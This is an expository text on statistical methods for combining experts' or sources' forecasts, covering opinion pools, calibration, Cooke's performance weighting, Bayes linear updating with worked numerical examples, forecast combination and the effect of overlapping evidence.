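When all the sources report the same probability, the linear and log pools return it, and people often take it for granted that a pool should. The multiplicative pool turns two reports of 0.7 into 0.845 if the prior was 0.5, because it treats each source as having separate evidence for raising the probability. If both sources had the same evidence, 0.7 would be right. Whether a pool should return the shared probability therefore depends on the sources' evidence, which a pool does not take into account.

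A more basic objection is that a group need not behave like one person. The conditions treat the pooled probability as the belief of a single rational agent, who must be consistent across different ways of dividing up the outcomes and different orders of learning. But a compromise among twelve jurors is nobody's belief, and it isn't obvious why it should have these properties. The coordinator is a single agent, but it can keep its own beliefs consistent without using any particular formula. In the merging example, a coordinator who has seen all three probabilities from each source knows more than one who has seen only two, so it might reasonably reach a different answer. The objection seems right to me about the merging test, which is a poor reason to prefer one pool over another. The coordinator would do better to ask which formula, if any, matches what a Bayesian would conclude from the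 reports.

### Whether a Bayesian coordinator can average

Suppose a Bayesian coordinator would adopt either source's probability if it heard from that source alone. Weatherson (2021), in *Mixing Expert Opinion*, cites two independent proofs that such a coordinator cannot respond to both sources by averaging their reports. For example, a source that reports 0 has ruled the event out, so the coordinator must also assign 0, whatever the other source reports. If the other source reports 0.6, averaging would give 0.3 instead.

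The problem also arises with less extreme reports, as the first identity shows. Write R₁ and R₂ for the reports, and suppose the final estimate is always wR₁ + (1 − w)R₂, with some weight on each source. After hearing only R₁, the coordinator's estimate is R₁. By the first identity, this must equal the average of the estimates it might hold after hearing R₂ as well:

wR₁ + (1 − w)E(R₂ | R₁) = R₁, so E(R₂ | R₁) = R₁.

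Swapping the sources gives E(R₁ | R₂) = R₂. The earlier result, E(R₂ | R₁) = R₁, implies that the covariance of the reports equals the variance of R₁, and this one implies that it equals the variance of R₂. The difference between the reports then has a variance of 0, so averaging is compatible with Bayesian updating only when the two sources always report the same probability.

The proof rules out averages, but not every linear formula. In the payout game, the reports of 11 and 10 are 4 and 3 above the prior of 7, and the right answer is 7 + 4 + 3 = 14. That formula is linear, but its weights on the two reports add up to 2. The proof also depends on a common prior. If two sources have the same evidence and differ only in how they interpret it, averaging may still be sensible.

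Weatherson works through three cases to find out what a Bayesian should do instead. Carmen has an urn with 25 white and 25 black marbles. She secretly marks one, puts it in a jar with nine others drawn at random, and shows the jar to an expert, Ivy. The marked marble is equally likely to be any of the ten, so if Ivy sees seven white marbles, she gives probability 0.7 to the marked one being white. A listener who hears "0.7" can work out that Ivy saw seven white marbles and three black ones.

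In one case, Carmen replaces all nine unmarked marbles with a fresh draw before showing the jar to a second expert, Zack. The listener should then combine the two reports with the multiplicative pool, which gives 0.845 if both experts say 0.7.

In another case, Carmen replaces only some of the unmarked marbles, so the experts share part of their evidence. The exact answers have no neat formula, but Weatherson computes them and finds that a simple mixture comes close:

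(1 − k) × (log pool) + k × (multiplicative pool),

where k is the share of the evidence that is independent. For reports of 0.9 and 0.5 with k at one half, this gives 0.825.

In the last case, one expert sees a jar of 20 marbles and the other sees ten of the same marbles. The listener doesn't know which expert saw more, and the experts round their reports to the nearest 0.1 so that the numbers don't reveal it. The best response is roughly to adopt whichever report is further from the prior, since a strong view is a sign of more evidence. Reports of 0.9 and 0.5 lead to 0.900, and reports of 0.2 and 0.6 lead to 0.200. The rule is only approximate when the reports are about equally far from the prior, as with reports of 0.3 and 0.6, which lead to 0.348.

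For reports of 0.9 and 0.5, the linear pool gives 0.70, which is well below the right answer in all of these cases. Weatherson concludes that pools are of little use, even as approximations. Some philosophers have turned to the log pool because the proof against averaging doesn't apply to it, but he points out that it also never gives an answer outside the range of the reports.

The best defence of pools is that a coordinator can use them in practice. A pool needs at most one weight per source, whereas a full Bayesian needs a probability for every combination of reports that might arrive. If five sources each report to the nearest 10%, there are 161,051 combinations. Few people could say in advance how likely a wine critic is to give a particular wine 70%, let alone how that depends on what four other critics say.

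Weatherson's examples don't fully answer this defence. His mixture is as easy to compute as a pool, but the coordinator has to supply k, which Carmen announces to everyone in the urn game. He accepts that the number of facts needed to describe how experts are related roughly doubles with each expert added, and that he has no good approximation for large groups. His shortcuts also use the log pool when the experts share all their evidence or hold equally strong views. So a coordinator should use whatever it knows about how its sources are related, and if it knows nothing, it may have little choice but to pool. The proof against averaging shows that the result won't be exactly right, but not how large the error will be.

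### Why an average of calibrated forecasts is miscalibrated

When the sources are calibrated, their average predictably errs toward caution. Suppose an event has a prior of 0.5, and two calibrated sources with independent evidence each report either 0.8 or 0.2. When both report 0.8, the odds are 4 × 4 = 16 to 1, so the event happens 94% of the time, but the average is only 80%. When both report 0.2, the event happens 6% of the time, but the average is 20%.

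Gneiting and Ranjan prove a general version of this in *Combining Predictive Distributions* (2011), extending their earlier result for yes-or-no events. They score each outcome by the probability that the forecast gave to values at or below it. For a calibrated forecast, these scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1, with a variance of 1/12. A linear pool's score is the weighted average of its sources' scores. If the sources are calibrated but their scores differ, averaging brings the variance below 1/12, and the pool's scores bunch in the middle. Outcomes therefore land near the centre of the pooled forecast too often, which means the forecast is too wide.

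In the running example, if A has seen everything that B has seen, the midpoint of their reports has an expected squared error of 42.5, while the linear pool's variance averages 47.5. If A and B instead have independent noisy readings of the quantity, the expected squared error is 32.5 and the pool's variance averages 57.5. In the first case, the coordinator would have done better to ignore B, because A's report alone has a variance of 40.

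This flaw can be an advantage in practice, because experts often give ranges that are too narrow, and a formula that widens them may bring them closer to the truth. Gneiting and Ranjan think this helps explain why linear pools have done so well in applications. But if every forecast is already too wide, no choice of weights will let the pool correct them. The coordinator then needs a formula that can also sharpen the result, such as extremizing, which moves an averaged probability away from the prior.

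### Equal weights or earned weights

The theory so far doesn't determine the weights. As Dietrich notes, Genest and Zidek complained in their review that nobody could give a definite account of how to choose or interpret them. Equal weights, the usual default, are easy to defend to the sources and need no data.

Another option is to give more weight to sources that report smaller variances. This makes sense if the variances are honest and accurate, but it also rewards overconfidence. In *Supplementary Information for Structured Expert Judgment*, Cooke (2022) finds that the experts in his data who gave small variances were not generally the accurate ones.

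Cooke's method, known as the classical model, weights experts by their performance on test questions. The analyst knows the answers, or will soon, but the experts do not. For each question, an expert gives several quantiles, which are values that the truth has a stated chance of falling below. In a simple version, these are the 5%, 50% and 95% quantiles. They divide the range into four intervals, which should contain the truth 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the time.

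The analyst first works out a calibration score. Suppose there are ten questions, and let s be the share of true answers that fell in each interval and p the share that should have. The analyst computes

2 × 10 × Σ s ln(s/p),

which is 0 if the shares match perfectly and grows as they diverge. The calibration score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least this badly by chance, using a standard approximation (the chi-square distribution). Suppose three experts have two, four and six true answers outside their 90% ranges, split evenly between the two ends, with the rest split evenly between the middle intervals. Their calibration scores are about 0.83, 0.10 and 0.002.

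An expert could get a good calibration score with very wide ranges, so the analyst also computes an information score, which measures how concentrated the expert's distributions are compared with a flat distribution over the whole plausible range. If the plausible range is 0 to 100, an expert whose quantiles are 30, 50 and 70 scores 0.55, and one whose quantiles are 40, 50 and 60 scores 1.15. Halving the width of the expert's range roughly doubles the information score here, but calibration scores can differ by a factor of hundreds, so narrow ranges can't make up for bad calibration.

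The analyst then multiplies the two scores and gives a weight of zero to any expert whose calibration score is below a cut-off. Suppose the first expert has an information score of 0.55 and the second and third have 1.15. With a cut-off of 0.05, the third expert gets no weight. The products for the first and second experts are about 0.46 and 0.12, so their weights are 0.80 and 0.20. The cut-off makes the weight a proper score in the long run, but the theory does not determine its value. Analysts often choose the value that gives the pooled forecast the best combined score on the test questions, which typically leaves only one or two experts with any weight.

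Cooke compared a linear pool using performance weights with one using equal weights in each of 58 studies carried out between 2006 and 2021. The performance-weighted pool had the better calibration score in 45 studies, the better information score in 56 and the better combined score in 53. In a 2018 ice-sheet study with 20 experts, switching from equal to performance weights raised the calibration score from 0.128 to 0.942. But in a study of oil the switch lowered it from 0.881 to 0.128, and in one on Spain both pools had calibration scores below 0.0001.

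These comparisons make the method look better than it is, because they use the same questions to set the weights and judge the results. A fairer test uses some of the questions to set the weights and the rest to score the pools. Cooke reports that performance weights also do better in such tests, with a probability of about 2 in 10 million that the difference is due to chance. However, these tests cannot include the step that optimizes the cut-off.

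Cooke also tested whether experts differ in skill by randomly shuffling answers among the members of each panel, 1,000 times per study. If the differences were only noise, the real panels would look like the shuffled ones. They did not, although he estimates that skill differences may be absent in a fifth to a quarter of the studies. This is good evidence that some experts are better than others, but it doesn't show that his formula makes the best use of the difference. All of these figures come from Cooke, who invented the method, so independent tests would carry more weight.

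Cooke's method usually uses ten test questions, which he accepts can reveal only large differences between experts. Test questions may also fail to represent the questions that matter. Dong, Liao and colleagues (2022), in *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis*, used Cooke's method to weight eight experts on the US steel industry. Nine test questions produced weights from 0.299 to less than 0.001. One of the real questions asked what share of pig iron goes into one type of furnace. Seven experts said most of it, but the expert with the highest weight said less than half, apparently by mistake. The pooled distribution was nearly flat. Dong and colleagues suggest giving each expert separate weights for separate areas of expertise, but that would require more test questions in each area.

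Performance weights also don't account for overlap between sources. If two experts have read the same report and both do well on the test questions, the pool will count that report twice. To correct for this, the coordinator needs weights that depend on the covariance between the sources as well as on how good each one is.

### Weights without test questions

Test questions are less practical when sources give probabilities for events instead of ranges for quantities. A single outcome can't show whether a 70% forecast was right, so measuring an expert's calibration takes many more questions. Hanea, Wilkinson and colleagues point out in *Mathematically aggregating experts' predictions of possible futures* that the evidence for performance weights comes entirely from studies of quantities.

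They looked for signs of a good forecaster that don't require test questions. Some signs are in the numbers, such as how extreme an expert's probabilities are, how finely graded they are, and how wide a range the expert puts around them. Others are in the expert's behaviour, such as the quality of their reasoning, how much they engage with the task, and whether they change their mind. In two of the three datasets, experts gave a private estimate, saw the other estimates and the reasons for them, discussed the differences, and then gave another private estimate. A coordinator who receives only one number from each source would have few of these signs.

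Most of the methods that Hanea and colleagues tried beat both the simple average and the median. But most performed similarly, and only a couple were consistently among the best or the worst. For a coordinator with no track record to use, the choice of weights may therefore matter less than whether to use an average at all. With A and B, for example, every set of weights gives an estimate between 56 and 60, while the multiplicative pool gives 60.6.

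## Combining means and variances by linear Bayesian updating

A Bayesian coordinator treats reports as data. It compares each report with the one it expected and revises its estimate according to how strongly such differences usually correlate with the truth. *Learning from Experts* (Valsecchi, 2008) contrasts this approach with the game-theoretic one, in which an expert may slant a message to influence the listener's decision. The Bayesian approach assumes that experts report honestly, so it suits a coordinator that has already dealt with the incentives to misreport.

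A full Bayesian analysis of five sources could need 161,051 probabilities. Linear Bayesian updating needs only means, variances and covariances. For five sources, there are 27 of these: the prior mean and variance, a mean and variance for each report, five covariances between a report and the truth, and ten covariances between pairs of reports.

### Deriving the formula

Take one source first. Write Y for the unknown quantity and R for the report, which is itself uncertain until it arrives. The coordinator looks for an estimate of the form

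E(Y) + w × (R − E(R)).

The part in brackets is the surprise, meaning the gap between the report and what the coordinator expected it to be. The estimate has to start from the prior mean, because any other starting point would make it too high or too low on average. Its expected squared error is

Var(Y) − 2w Cov(Y, R) + w² Var(R).

This is a U-shaped function of w, with its minimum at w = Cov(Y, R)/Var(R). A report therefore gets a large weight if it follows the truth closely and a small weight if it varies a lot for other reasons.

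With two sources, the best weights leave an error that has zero covariance with each report. If the error still had some covariance with A's report, the coordinator could reduce it by giving that report slightly more or less weight. This condition gives one equation per source:

w_A Var(R_A) + w_B Cov(R_A, R_B) = Cov(Y, R_A)

w_A Cov(R_A, R_B) + w_B Var(R_B) = Cov(Y, R_B).

For any number of sources, let R be the list of reports and Var(R) the matrix (a square table) of their variances and covariances. Then

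estimate = E(Y) + Cov(Y, R) Var(R)⁻¹ (R − E(R))

remaining variance = Var(Y) − Cov(Y, R) Var(R)⁻¹ Cov(R, Y).

The estimate is the prior mean plus covariance times inverse variance times surprise. The inverse variance accounts for reports that tend to move together, so the coordinator doesn't count one surprise twice. The formula for the remaining variance does not contain the reported values. Astfalck, Bird and Williamson (2024), in *Generalised Bayes Linear Inference*, point out that this formula is in effect a prior calculation, which the coordinator could do before hearing from anyone.

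### Expectation as the basic notion

Most statisticians start with a full probability distribution and derive averages from it. Bruno de Finetti started with expectation instead. Probability is then a special case of expectation, because the probability of an event is the expectation of a quantity that equals 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Cumming and Vernon (2010) observe in *Introduction to Bayes Linear Statistics* that starting from probabilities is much more demanding, because it requires specifying infinitely many of them to derive a single average for a continuous quantity.

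Michael Goldstein turned this idea into a method for revising beliefs in a series of papers that began in 1981, and he and David Wooff set out the full theory in a 2007 book. One of Goldstein's principles is that people should specify only the beliefs they are willing and able to quantify honestly. Wisse (2012), in *On Taking a Moment to Learn from Experts*, studied the method for the Dutch armed forces, which often have little data and depend on experts with no training in probability theory. The coordinator has an even stronger reason to adopt the principle, because it has received only two numbers from each source and would have to invent the rest of any complete distribution.

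According to mogp-emulator's *Discussion*, part of the documentation of a statistical software package, a person's actual later expectation should equal the linear estimate plus a remainder that averages zero and is uncorrelated with the data. A coordinator who would prefer a full analysis can therefore treat the linear estimate as a forecast of what that analysis would conclude. Many full distributions share the same means, variances and covariances, and a Bayesian who used the correct one would end up, on average, with a remaining variance no higher than the linear formula gives.

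### What calibration supplies

The general formula requires the covariance between each report and the truth. The coordinator would normally need a record of past cases to estimate it, but a calibrated source makes the record unnecessary. When such a source reports r, the truth averages r. It follows that E(RY) = E(R²), and subtracting the squared prior mean from both sides gives

Cov(Y, R) = Var(R).

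Satopää and colleagues call this the key to estimating the truth from reports without a set of known outcomes.

With one calibrated source, the weight Cov(Y, R)/Var(R) is 1, so the coordinator adopts the report unchanged. The general formula also corrects for a source that exaggerates. Suppose A's reports were always 1.5 times as far from 50 as they should be, so that it reported 65 instead of 60. Its reports would then have a variance of 60 × 1.5² = 135 and a covariance with the truth of 60 × 1.5 = 90. The weight would be 90/135, or 2/3, and the estimate would again be 50 + 2/3 × 15 = 60.

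With two calibrated sources, the coordinator lacks only the covariance between their reports, which is the overlap. With ten sources, it lacks 45 covariances, one for each pair.

This assumes that the coordinator knows the variance of each report. The identity uses the expected remaining variance, but each source reports its actual remaining variance. The figures of 60 and 50 found earlier for A and B are therefore exact only if each source's remaining variance does not depend on what the source observed.

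The shortcut can fail, as it does for the rain forecaster from the beginning. After a forecast of 60%, subtracting the remaining variance from the prior variance gives 0.21 − 0.24 = −0.03, but a variance cannot be negative. After a forecast of 20%, the same subtraction gives 0.05. The correct figure is 0.03, the average of the two results weighted by how often each forecast occurs. A coordinator who hears from the same source on many similar questions can average the reported variances before subtracting.

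### Solving the running example

Suppose A and B have separate evidence about the same quantity, with errors that are independent given the quantity's true value. Their reports still have a positive covariance because both tend to be higher when the true value is higher. A's report has a covariance of 60 with the quantity, whose variance is 100, so if the true value is 10 higher, A's report is on average 6 higher. B's is on average 5 higher. The covariance between the reports is therefore 0.6 × 0.5 × 100 = 30.

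In the payout game the covariance was 0 because each source saw a different part of the total. The covariance can't be 0 here, because the remaining variance would then be 100 − 60 − 50 = −10. A and B must have learned some of the same things, even if they never read the same document.

The two equations are

60 w_A + 30 w_B = 60

30 w_A + 50 w_B = 50,

and the solution is w_A = 0.714 and w_B = 0.571. The surprises are 10 for A and 6 for B, so

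estimate = 50 + 0.714 × 10 + 0.571 × 6 = 60.57

remaining variance = 100 − 0.714 × 60 − 0.571 × 50 = 28.57.

The weights add up to 1.29, and the estimate is higher than both reports. Taking the reports in turn shows why. After hearing from A, the coordinator has an estimate of 60 and expects B to report 55, with a variance of 35, just as A would. B reports 56, which is lower than the coordinator's current estimate but 1 higher than expected, so the coordinator raises its estimate.

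The one-source formula gives the size of the change. Given A's report, the covariance between B's report and the truth falls from 50 to 20, so the estimate rises by 20/35 × 1 = 0.57. The estimate would have fallen only if B had reported less than 55.

The weights can exceed 1 in total because both reports already include the prior. Multiplying out the formula for the estimate gives

0.714 × 60 + 0.571 × 56 − 0.286 × 50 = 60.57.

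The three weights add up to 1, and the negative weight on the prior takes out the surplus.

### Counting the prior once

Precisions offer a quick check. The multiplicative pool, which adds the reports' precisions and subtracts the prior's once, is right for separate evidence of this kind. Its precision of 0.035 is a variance of 28.57, and its mean agrees too:

(0.025 × 60 + 0.020 × 56 − 0.010 × 50)/0.035 = 60.57.

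The subtraction is easy to forget because adding precisions is the textbook way to combine independent measurements. Without it, the total precision is 0.045, the variance is 22.2 and the estimate is 58.2. This estimate is too close to the prior, yet the coordinator believes it is more accurate than the correct one. Its actual expected squared error is 32.1, about 45% more than the calculated variance of 22.2.

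Suppose ten sources as well informed as B, each with separate evidence, all report 56. A coordinator who added their precisions but forgot the subtraction would get 56 with a variance of 5. The correct answer is 60.9 with a variance of 9.1, so the coordinator's estimate would be too low by more than two of its own standard deviations.

Simple addition would be correct for ten thermometers, because a thermometer's reading contains no prior. A coordinator therefore has to find out whether a source has sent a raw reading or a belief that already includes the prior. If A and B had sent estimates based only on their evidence, 66.7 and 62, the coordinator would have had to add the prior and would again have reached 60.57.

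### Checking the reports for surprises

Before relying on the estimate, the coordinator can check whether the reports are plausible given its assumptions. It squares the surprises and standardizes them, allowing for the covariance between the reports:

(R − E(R))ᵀ Var(R)⁻¹ (R − E(R)) = (50 × 10² − 2 × 30 × 10 × 6 + 60 × 6²)/2100 = 1.70.

The divisor is 60 × 50 − 30². If the assumed means, variances and covariance are right, the expected value of this figure is the number of reports, here 2, whatever the shape of the distributions. The reports of A and B therefore look ordinary. (The square root of the figure is a standard measure called the Mahalanobis distance.)

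The figure is also the sum of one contribution from each report. A's report was 10 away from what the coordinator expected, so it contributes 10²/60 = 1.67. After seeing A's report, the coordinator expected B to report 55. B's report was 1 away from that, so it contributes 1²/35 = 0.03.

If B had reported 90 instead, its part would have been 35²/35 = 35, for a total of 36.7. Under joint normality, a total this high would occur about once in 90 million cases. Without any assumption about the shape of the distributions, the chance is at most 2/36.7, or about 5%. The updating formula would still return an estimate of 80 with the same remaining variance as before, 28.57. This is a good reason to run the check routinely, as Bayes linear statisticians do. Cumming and Vernon list such diagnostic tools among the main features of the approach.

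A high value may mean that the prior is too narrow, that B understated its variance, or that B answered a different question, but it doesn't show which. A value near 0 on one question means little, but a long run of such values would suggest that the sources' estimates move less than the coordinator assumed. The check is also nearly useless for measuring overlap. If A had seen everything that B had seen, the result would have been 2.32, which is just as ordinary as 1.70.

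### When the linear answer is the full Bayesian answer

If the quantity and the reports are jointly normal, the linear estimate and variance are exactly what Bayes's theorem gives. Satopää and colleagues offer a reason to expect approximate normality. If many small, independent pieces of information each push the quantity up or down, and each source sees the sum of some of them, the sources' information will be close to jointly normal, because sums of many small independent effects tend towards a normal distribution.

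The linear estimate of the mean can equal the Bayesian one even when the distributions are not normal. Astfalck and colleagues use a 1969 result by Ericson to show that this holds for a much wider class of problems, including many with conjugate priors. For example, suppose we want to estimate how many birds pass per hour, and the prior is equivalent to seeing 25 birds in half an hour. In the usual model for counts, this prior has a mean of 50 and a variance of 100. A watches for 45 minutes and sees 50 birds, while B watches for a separate half-hour and sees 31. Including the prior, A's estimate is 75 birds in 1.25 hours, or 60 per hour, and B's is 56 birds in one hour. Counting the prior only once, the combined record is 106 birds in 1.75 hours, or 60.57 per hour, which is exactly what the linear formula gives.

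The variance agrees less well. In this model it equals the estimated rate divided by the hours of watching, or 60.57/1.75 = 34.6. The linear formula gives 28.57, the average over all the counts that A and B might have recorded. The model's variance is larger because the counts they did record were high, and higher rates come with more uncertainty. Under this model, A and B would also have reported variances of 48 and 56 instead of 40 and 50. A coordinator who subtracted those from 100 would have estimated 61.0, which is only slightly wrong.

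Wisse tested the variance formula on four families of non-normal distributions in which the linear mean is exact. The linear variance could be inaccurate, and adding information about asymmetry and the weight of the tails improved its accuracy by five to eleven orders of magnitude when the figures were exact. When Wisse derived the extra information from the kind of judgements experts can give, the improvement was one to two orders of magnitude in cases where the ordinary formula did badly. This is still a large gain, but the coordinator would have to ask each source for more than two numbers.

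### When it misleads

The linear estimate itself goes wrong when effects multiply instead of adding up. Suppose each coin in the payout game instead counts 3 for heads and 1 for tails, and the payout is the product, so it is 9, 3, 3 or 1, with a mean of 4. A source that sees one coin reports 6 for heads and 2 for tails. The reports are uncorrelated, so each gets a weight of 1. If both coins land heads, the linear estimate is 4 + 2 + 2 = 8, but the payout is 9. If both land tails, the estimate is 0 and the payout is 1. With one of each, the estimate is 4 and the payout is 3. The estimate is wrong by 1 every time, although anyone who understood the game could work out the payout from the reports.

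Costs and populations are often like this, with a few very large values and many small ones. The coordinator can often avoid the problem by asking for the mean and variance of the quantity's logarithm, because logarithms turn products into sums. The linear formula would then be exact in the multiplied game.

Linear updating is harder to apply to probabilities because they must stay between 0 and 1. Suppose an event has a prior of 0.5, and three calibrated sources with separate evidence each report either 0.8 or 0.2. Each report has a variance of 0.09 and each pair of reports has a covariance of 0.0324, so each source gets a weight of 0.581.

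| Reports | Linear estimate | Correct probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8, 0.8, 0.8 | 1.023 | 0.985 |
| 0.8, 0.8, 0.2 | 0.674 | 0.800 |

The linear formula gives the event a probability of more than 1 when the sources agree, and it is too cautious when they don't. Astfalck and colleagues have extended the theory to keep estimates within the permitted range by searching that range for the best answer. This doesn't help much with a single probability, because the nearest permitted value to 1.023 is 1, which would mean certainty.

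The coordinator gets better results by converting the probabilities to another scale before applying the linear formula. Separate pieces of evidence about a yes-or-no event multiply the odds, so their effects add exactly in log odds. Satopää and colleagues instead assume that the event happens if a hidden, normally distributed quantity exceeds some threshold. They apply the linear formula to that quantity and convert the result back to a probability. Applying the linear formula directly to the probabilities may be good enough if there are few sources and the probabilities are moderate, such as between 0.3 and 0.7.

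### Bates and Granger, Winkler, and Lindley

Economists arrived at similar formulas by studying forecast errors. Bates and Granger (1969) combined two sets of forecasts of airline passenger numbers, using the past errors of each to set the weights, and found that the combination could have a lower mean squared error than either set alone. *Forecast combinations* (2022), a review of the field, explains that the method chooses the weights that minimize the variance of the combined error. It assumes that each forecast is unbiased and that the error variances stay the same over time. The weights add up to 1, and the weight on A is

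(Var(e_B) − Cov(e_A, e_B)) / (Var(e_A) + Var(e_B) − 2 Cov(e_A, e_B)),

where e_A and e_B are the errors. For A and B in the running example, the errors have variances of 40 and 50 and a covariance of 20, so the weights are 0.6 and 0.4. The table compares the result with the other ways of combining the two reports.

| Method | Weight on A | Weight on B | Estimate | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
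| Linear Bayesian updating | 0.714 | 0.571 | 60.6 | 28.6 |
| Bates and Granger | 0.600 | 0.400 | 58.4 | 32.0 |
| Adding precisions, prior counted twice | 0.556 | 0.444 | 58.2 | 32.1 |
| Plain average | 0.500 | 0.500 | 58.0 | 32.5 |

Choosing the best weights that add up to 1 reduces the error of the plain average by only 0.5, and removing that restriction reduces it by a further 3.4. Granger and Ramanathan removed it in 1984 by regressing outcomes on past forecasts with a constant term and unrestricted weights. *Quantitative Methods in Finance* (2026) reports that they found this version had the smallest mean squared error of the three they considered. With enough past cases like the running example, the regression would converge to weights of 0.714 and 0.571 and a constant of −14.3, so it amounts to linear Bayesian updating with estimated covariances.

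Robert Winkler's *Combining Probability Distributions from Dependent Information Sources* (1981) treats each report as the truth plus an error and lets the errors depend on one another. If the errors are jointly normal with a mean of zero and the coordinator has no prior opinion, the weights are the same as those of Bates and Granger. Each error is independent of the truth, so reports vary more than the truth does, whereas calibrated reports vary less. The model therefore fits the estimates suggested by A's and B's evidence alone, 66.7 and 62, but not their reports of 60 and 56. A coordinator who put those reports into the model, with variances of 40 and 50 and independent errors, would count the prior twice and get a mean of 58.2 and a variance of 22.2.

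Dennis Lindley, in *Reconciliation of Probability Distributions* (1983), considered several people who each give a mean and a standard deviation, as A and B in effect do. The usual treatment assumed normal errors. Lindley showed the advantages of t-distributions, which resemble the normal but make large errors much more likely. The difference matters when reports conflict. If B had reported 90, its evidence alone would have pointed to 130, and the linear estimate would have been 80. If B's error instead follows a fairly heavy-tailed t-distribution, with 4 degrees of freedom and the same scale, the estimate is about 63 with a variance of about 41, so the coordinator nearly ignores B. This seems a more sensible response to such an implausible report, but it requires an extra assumption about how often sources make large errors, and the estimate no longer has a simple formula.

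All these models need the covariances, and estimating them from past errors has proved difficult. Clemen and Winkler (1986), in *Combining Economic Forecasts*, tested the normal model on forecasts from four major econometric models. The forecasts covered nominal and real growth in US gross national product at four horizons, giving eight series. In the main results, with weights based on the previous 20 quarters of errors, the normal model had a higher mean squared error than the plain average on seven of the eight. For nominal growth four quarters ahead, its error was 76.5, against 47.9 for the plain average. Regression with a constant and unrestricted weights did worse than the plain average on six series, despite its advantage in theory.

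Forecasters have seen the same pattern so often that they call it the forecast combination puzzle, and *Corrected Forecast Combinations* (2026) still describes Bates and Granger's weights as performing poorly in practice. Judging by the table, this may be because the best weights that add up to 1 are so little better than equal ones that a small error in estimating them can outweigh the gain.

These results are stronger evidence against weights estimated from short records than against the formula itself. A coordinator with calibrated sources and a known prior has fewer numbers to estimate, because the reported variances supply everything except the overlap. But the overlap also caused the most trouble with the econometric models. Clemen and Winkler found that when errors are highly correlated, small changes in the correlations produce very different weights. When they set the covariances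 to zero, the error for nominal growth four quarters ahead fell from 76.5 to 50.9.

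## When the overlap between the sources' evidence is unknown

The updating formula gave 60.57 for the running example with the covariance between the two reports set to 30, the value for separate evidence with independent errors. A coordinator who sees only the reports doesn't know their covariance. The table shows the formula's results for the same reports with other covariances.

| Covariance | Weight on A | Weight on B | Estimate | Remaining variance |
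|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 (B's evidence lies within A's) | 1.000 | 0.000 | 60.0 | 40.0 |
| 40 | 0.714 | 0.429 | 59.7 | 35.7 |
| 30 | 0.714 | 0.571 | 60.6 | 28.6 |
| 20 | 0.769 | 0.692 | 61.8 | 19.2 |
| 10 | 0.862 | 0.828 | 63.6 | 6.9 |

The estimate moves by about 4, but the variance falls almost sixfold. Suppose a decision depends on whether the quantity is above 55. If everything is jointly normal, the probability that it is is 79% with a covariance of 50, 85% with 30 and 99.9% with 10. *Combining Probability Distributions from Dependent Information Sources* likewise describes the combined distribution in Winkler's 1981 model as quite sensitive to dependence.

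Assuming too little overlap is more dangerous than assuming too much. A coordinator who assumes a covariance of 50 ignores B and has an expected squared error of 40, as it claims, whatever the true covariance is. If it assumes 10 when the true covariance is 50, it claims a variance of 6.9 but has an expected squared error of 64, which is worse than if it had ignored B.

The weights for a covariance of 30 are a reasonable compromise. Their expected squared error is 12.2 if the true covariance is 10 and 44.9 if it is 50, compared with the best possible 6.9 and 40. But the variance the coordinator would claim, 28.6, is far too high in the first case and far too low in the second. The coordinator can get a decent estimate without knowing the overlap, but it can't tell how uncertain that estimate is.

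### Which overlaps are possible

Knowing how much information each source has can rule out some overlaps. Suppose the quantity is the sum of many small independent pieces, and each source sees some of them. If A's pieces account for 60% of the prior variance and B's for 50%, the pieces they share must account for at least 10%, because the total can't exceed 100%. Similarly, Satopää and colleagues point out that two forecasters who each know 60% of all the information must share at least 20% of it.

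With an overlap of 10%, A and B together have seen every piece, so the full-evidence estimate has no remaining variance. The reports-only estimate still has a variance of 6.9. Each report gives only the total of that source's pieces, so the coordinator can't tell how much of each total came from the pieces A and B share. To get the right answer, it would have to subtract that shared amount once from the sum of the two totals, and 6.9 is the variance of the shared amount given the reports.

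Evidence doesn't always come in separate pieces. Without that assumption, the rules of covariance require only that the remaining variance is never negative. For A and B this allows any covariance from 5.5 to 54.5, and for the two forecasters with 60% each it allows an overlap as low as 12%. The middle of the range for A and B is 30, where the errors are independent given the truth. At either end the errors are perfectly correlated, so the coordinator could cancel them completely by combining the reports. Few real sources are likely to have errors like that. If the evidence does come in separate pieces, the simple count gives the better lower limit.

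### How many independent sources the reports are worth

With many sources, it helps to express the overlap as a number of independent sources. Suppose n sources each estimate a quantity from their evidence alone, without a prior. Each error has variance v, and each pair of errors has correlation r. The sum of the errors contains n variances and n(n − 1) covariances, so the variance of the average is

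(nv + n(n − 1)rv)/n² = v(1 + (n − 1)r)/n.

The average of k independent sources would have a variance of v/k. Setting the two equal gives

k = n/(1 + (n − 1)r).

| Correlation of errors | 2 sources | 10 sources | 100 sources | No limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.82 | 5.26 | 9.17 | 10 |
| 0.3 | 1.54 | 2.70 | 3.26 | 3.33 |
| 0.5 | 1.33 | 1.82 | 1.98 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 1.11 | 1.22 | 1.25 | 1.25 |

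Ten sources whose errors have a correlation of 0.8 are equivalent to 1.22 independent sources, and adding more can't raise that number above 1.25. Each source's error is in effect the sum of a part common to all the sources, with variance rv, and a part private to that source. Averaging more sources shrinks the contribution of the private parts towards zero but leaves the common part unchanged, so k can never exceed 1/r.

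Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, derived bounds of this kind for jointly normal errors and found that the upper bounds tend to be "remarkably low". Morrison and Schmittlein (1991), in *How Many Forecasters Do You Really Have*, explained the result geometrically and described the information that one more correlated expert adds as "usually very little".

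A coordinator with ten such sources would therefore gain much more from one equally good source with independent errors than from any number of extra sources like those it has. The new source would raise the total from 1.22 to 2.22. *Methods for Combining Experts' Probability Assessments* similarly calls for ways of training experts that leave their opinions relatively independent.

The formula doesn't work for reports that already include a prior. In the earlier example, the ten sources as well informed as B had errors with a correlation of 0.5, but only because they shared a prior. The formula would count them as 1.82 sources and give a variance of 27.5, but the correct variance was 9.1. The coordinator should remove the prior from each report before counting sources.

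### Estimating the overlap from past reports

If A and B have both reported on many similar questions, the coordinator can estimate the covariance of their reports. For each question, it multiplies the deviation of A's report from the prior mean by the deviation of B's, then averages the products. If the sources are calibrated, it doesn't need to know the outcomes, because the overlap depends only on how the reports vary together.

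The estimate is very rough unless the record is long. If the true covariance is 30 and everything is jointly normal, an estimate from 20 past questions has a standard error of about 14. The coordinator might easily get 16 or 44, and so report a remaining variance of 15 or 38. It would need about 430 questions to reduce the standard error to 3.

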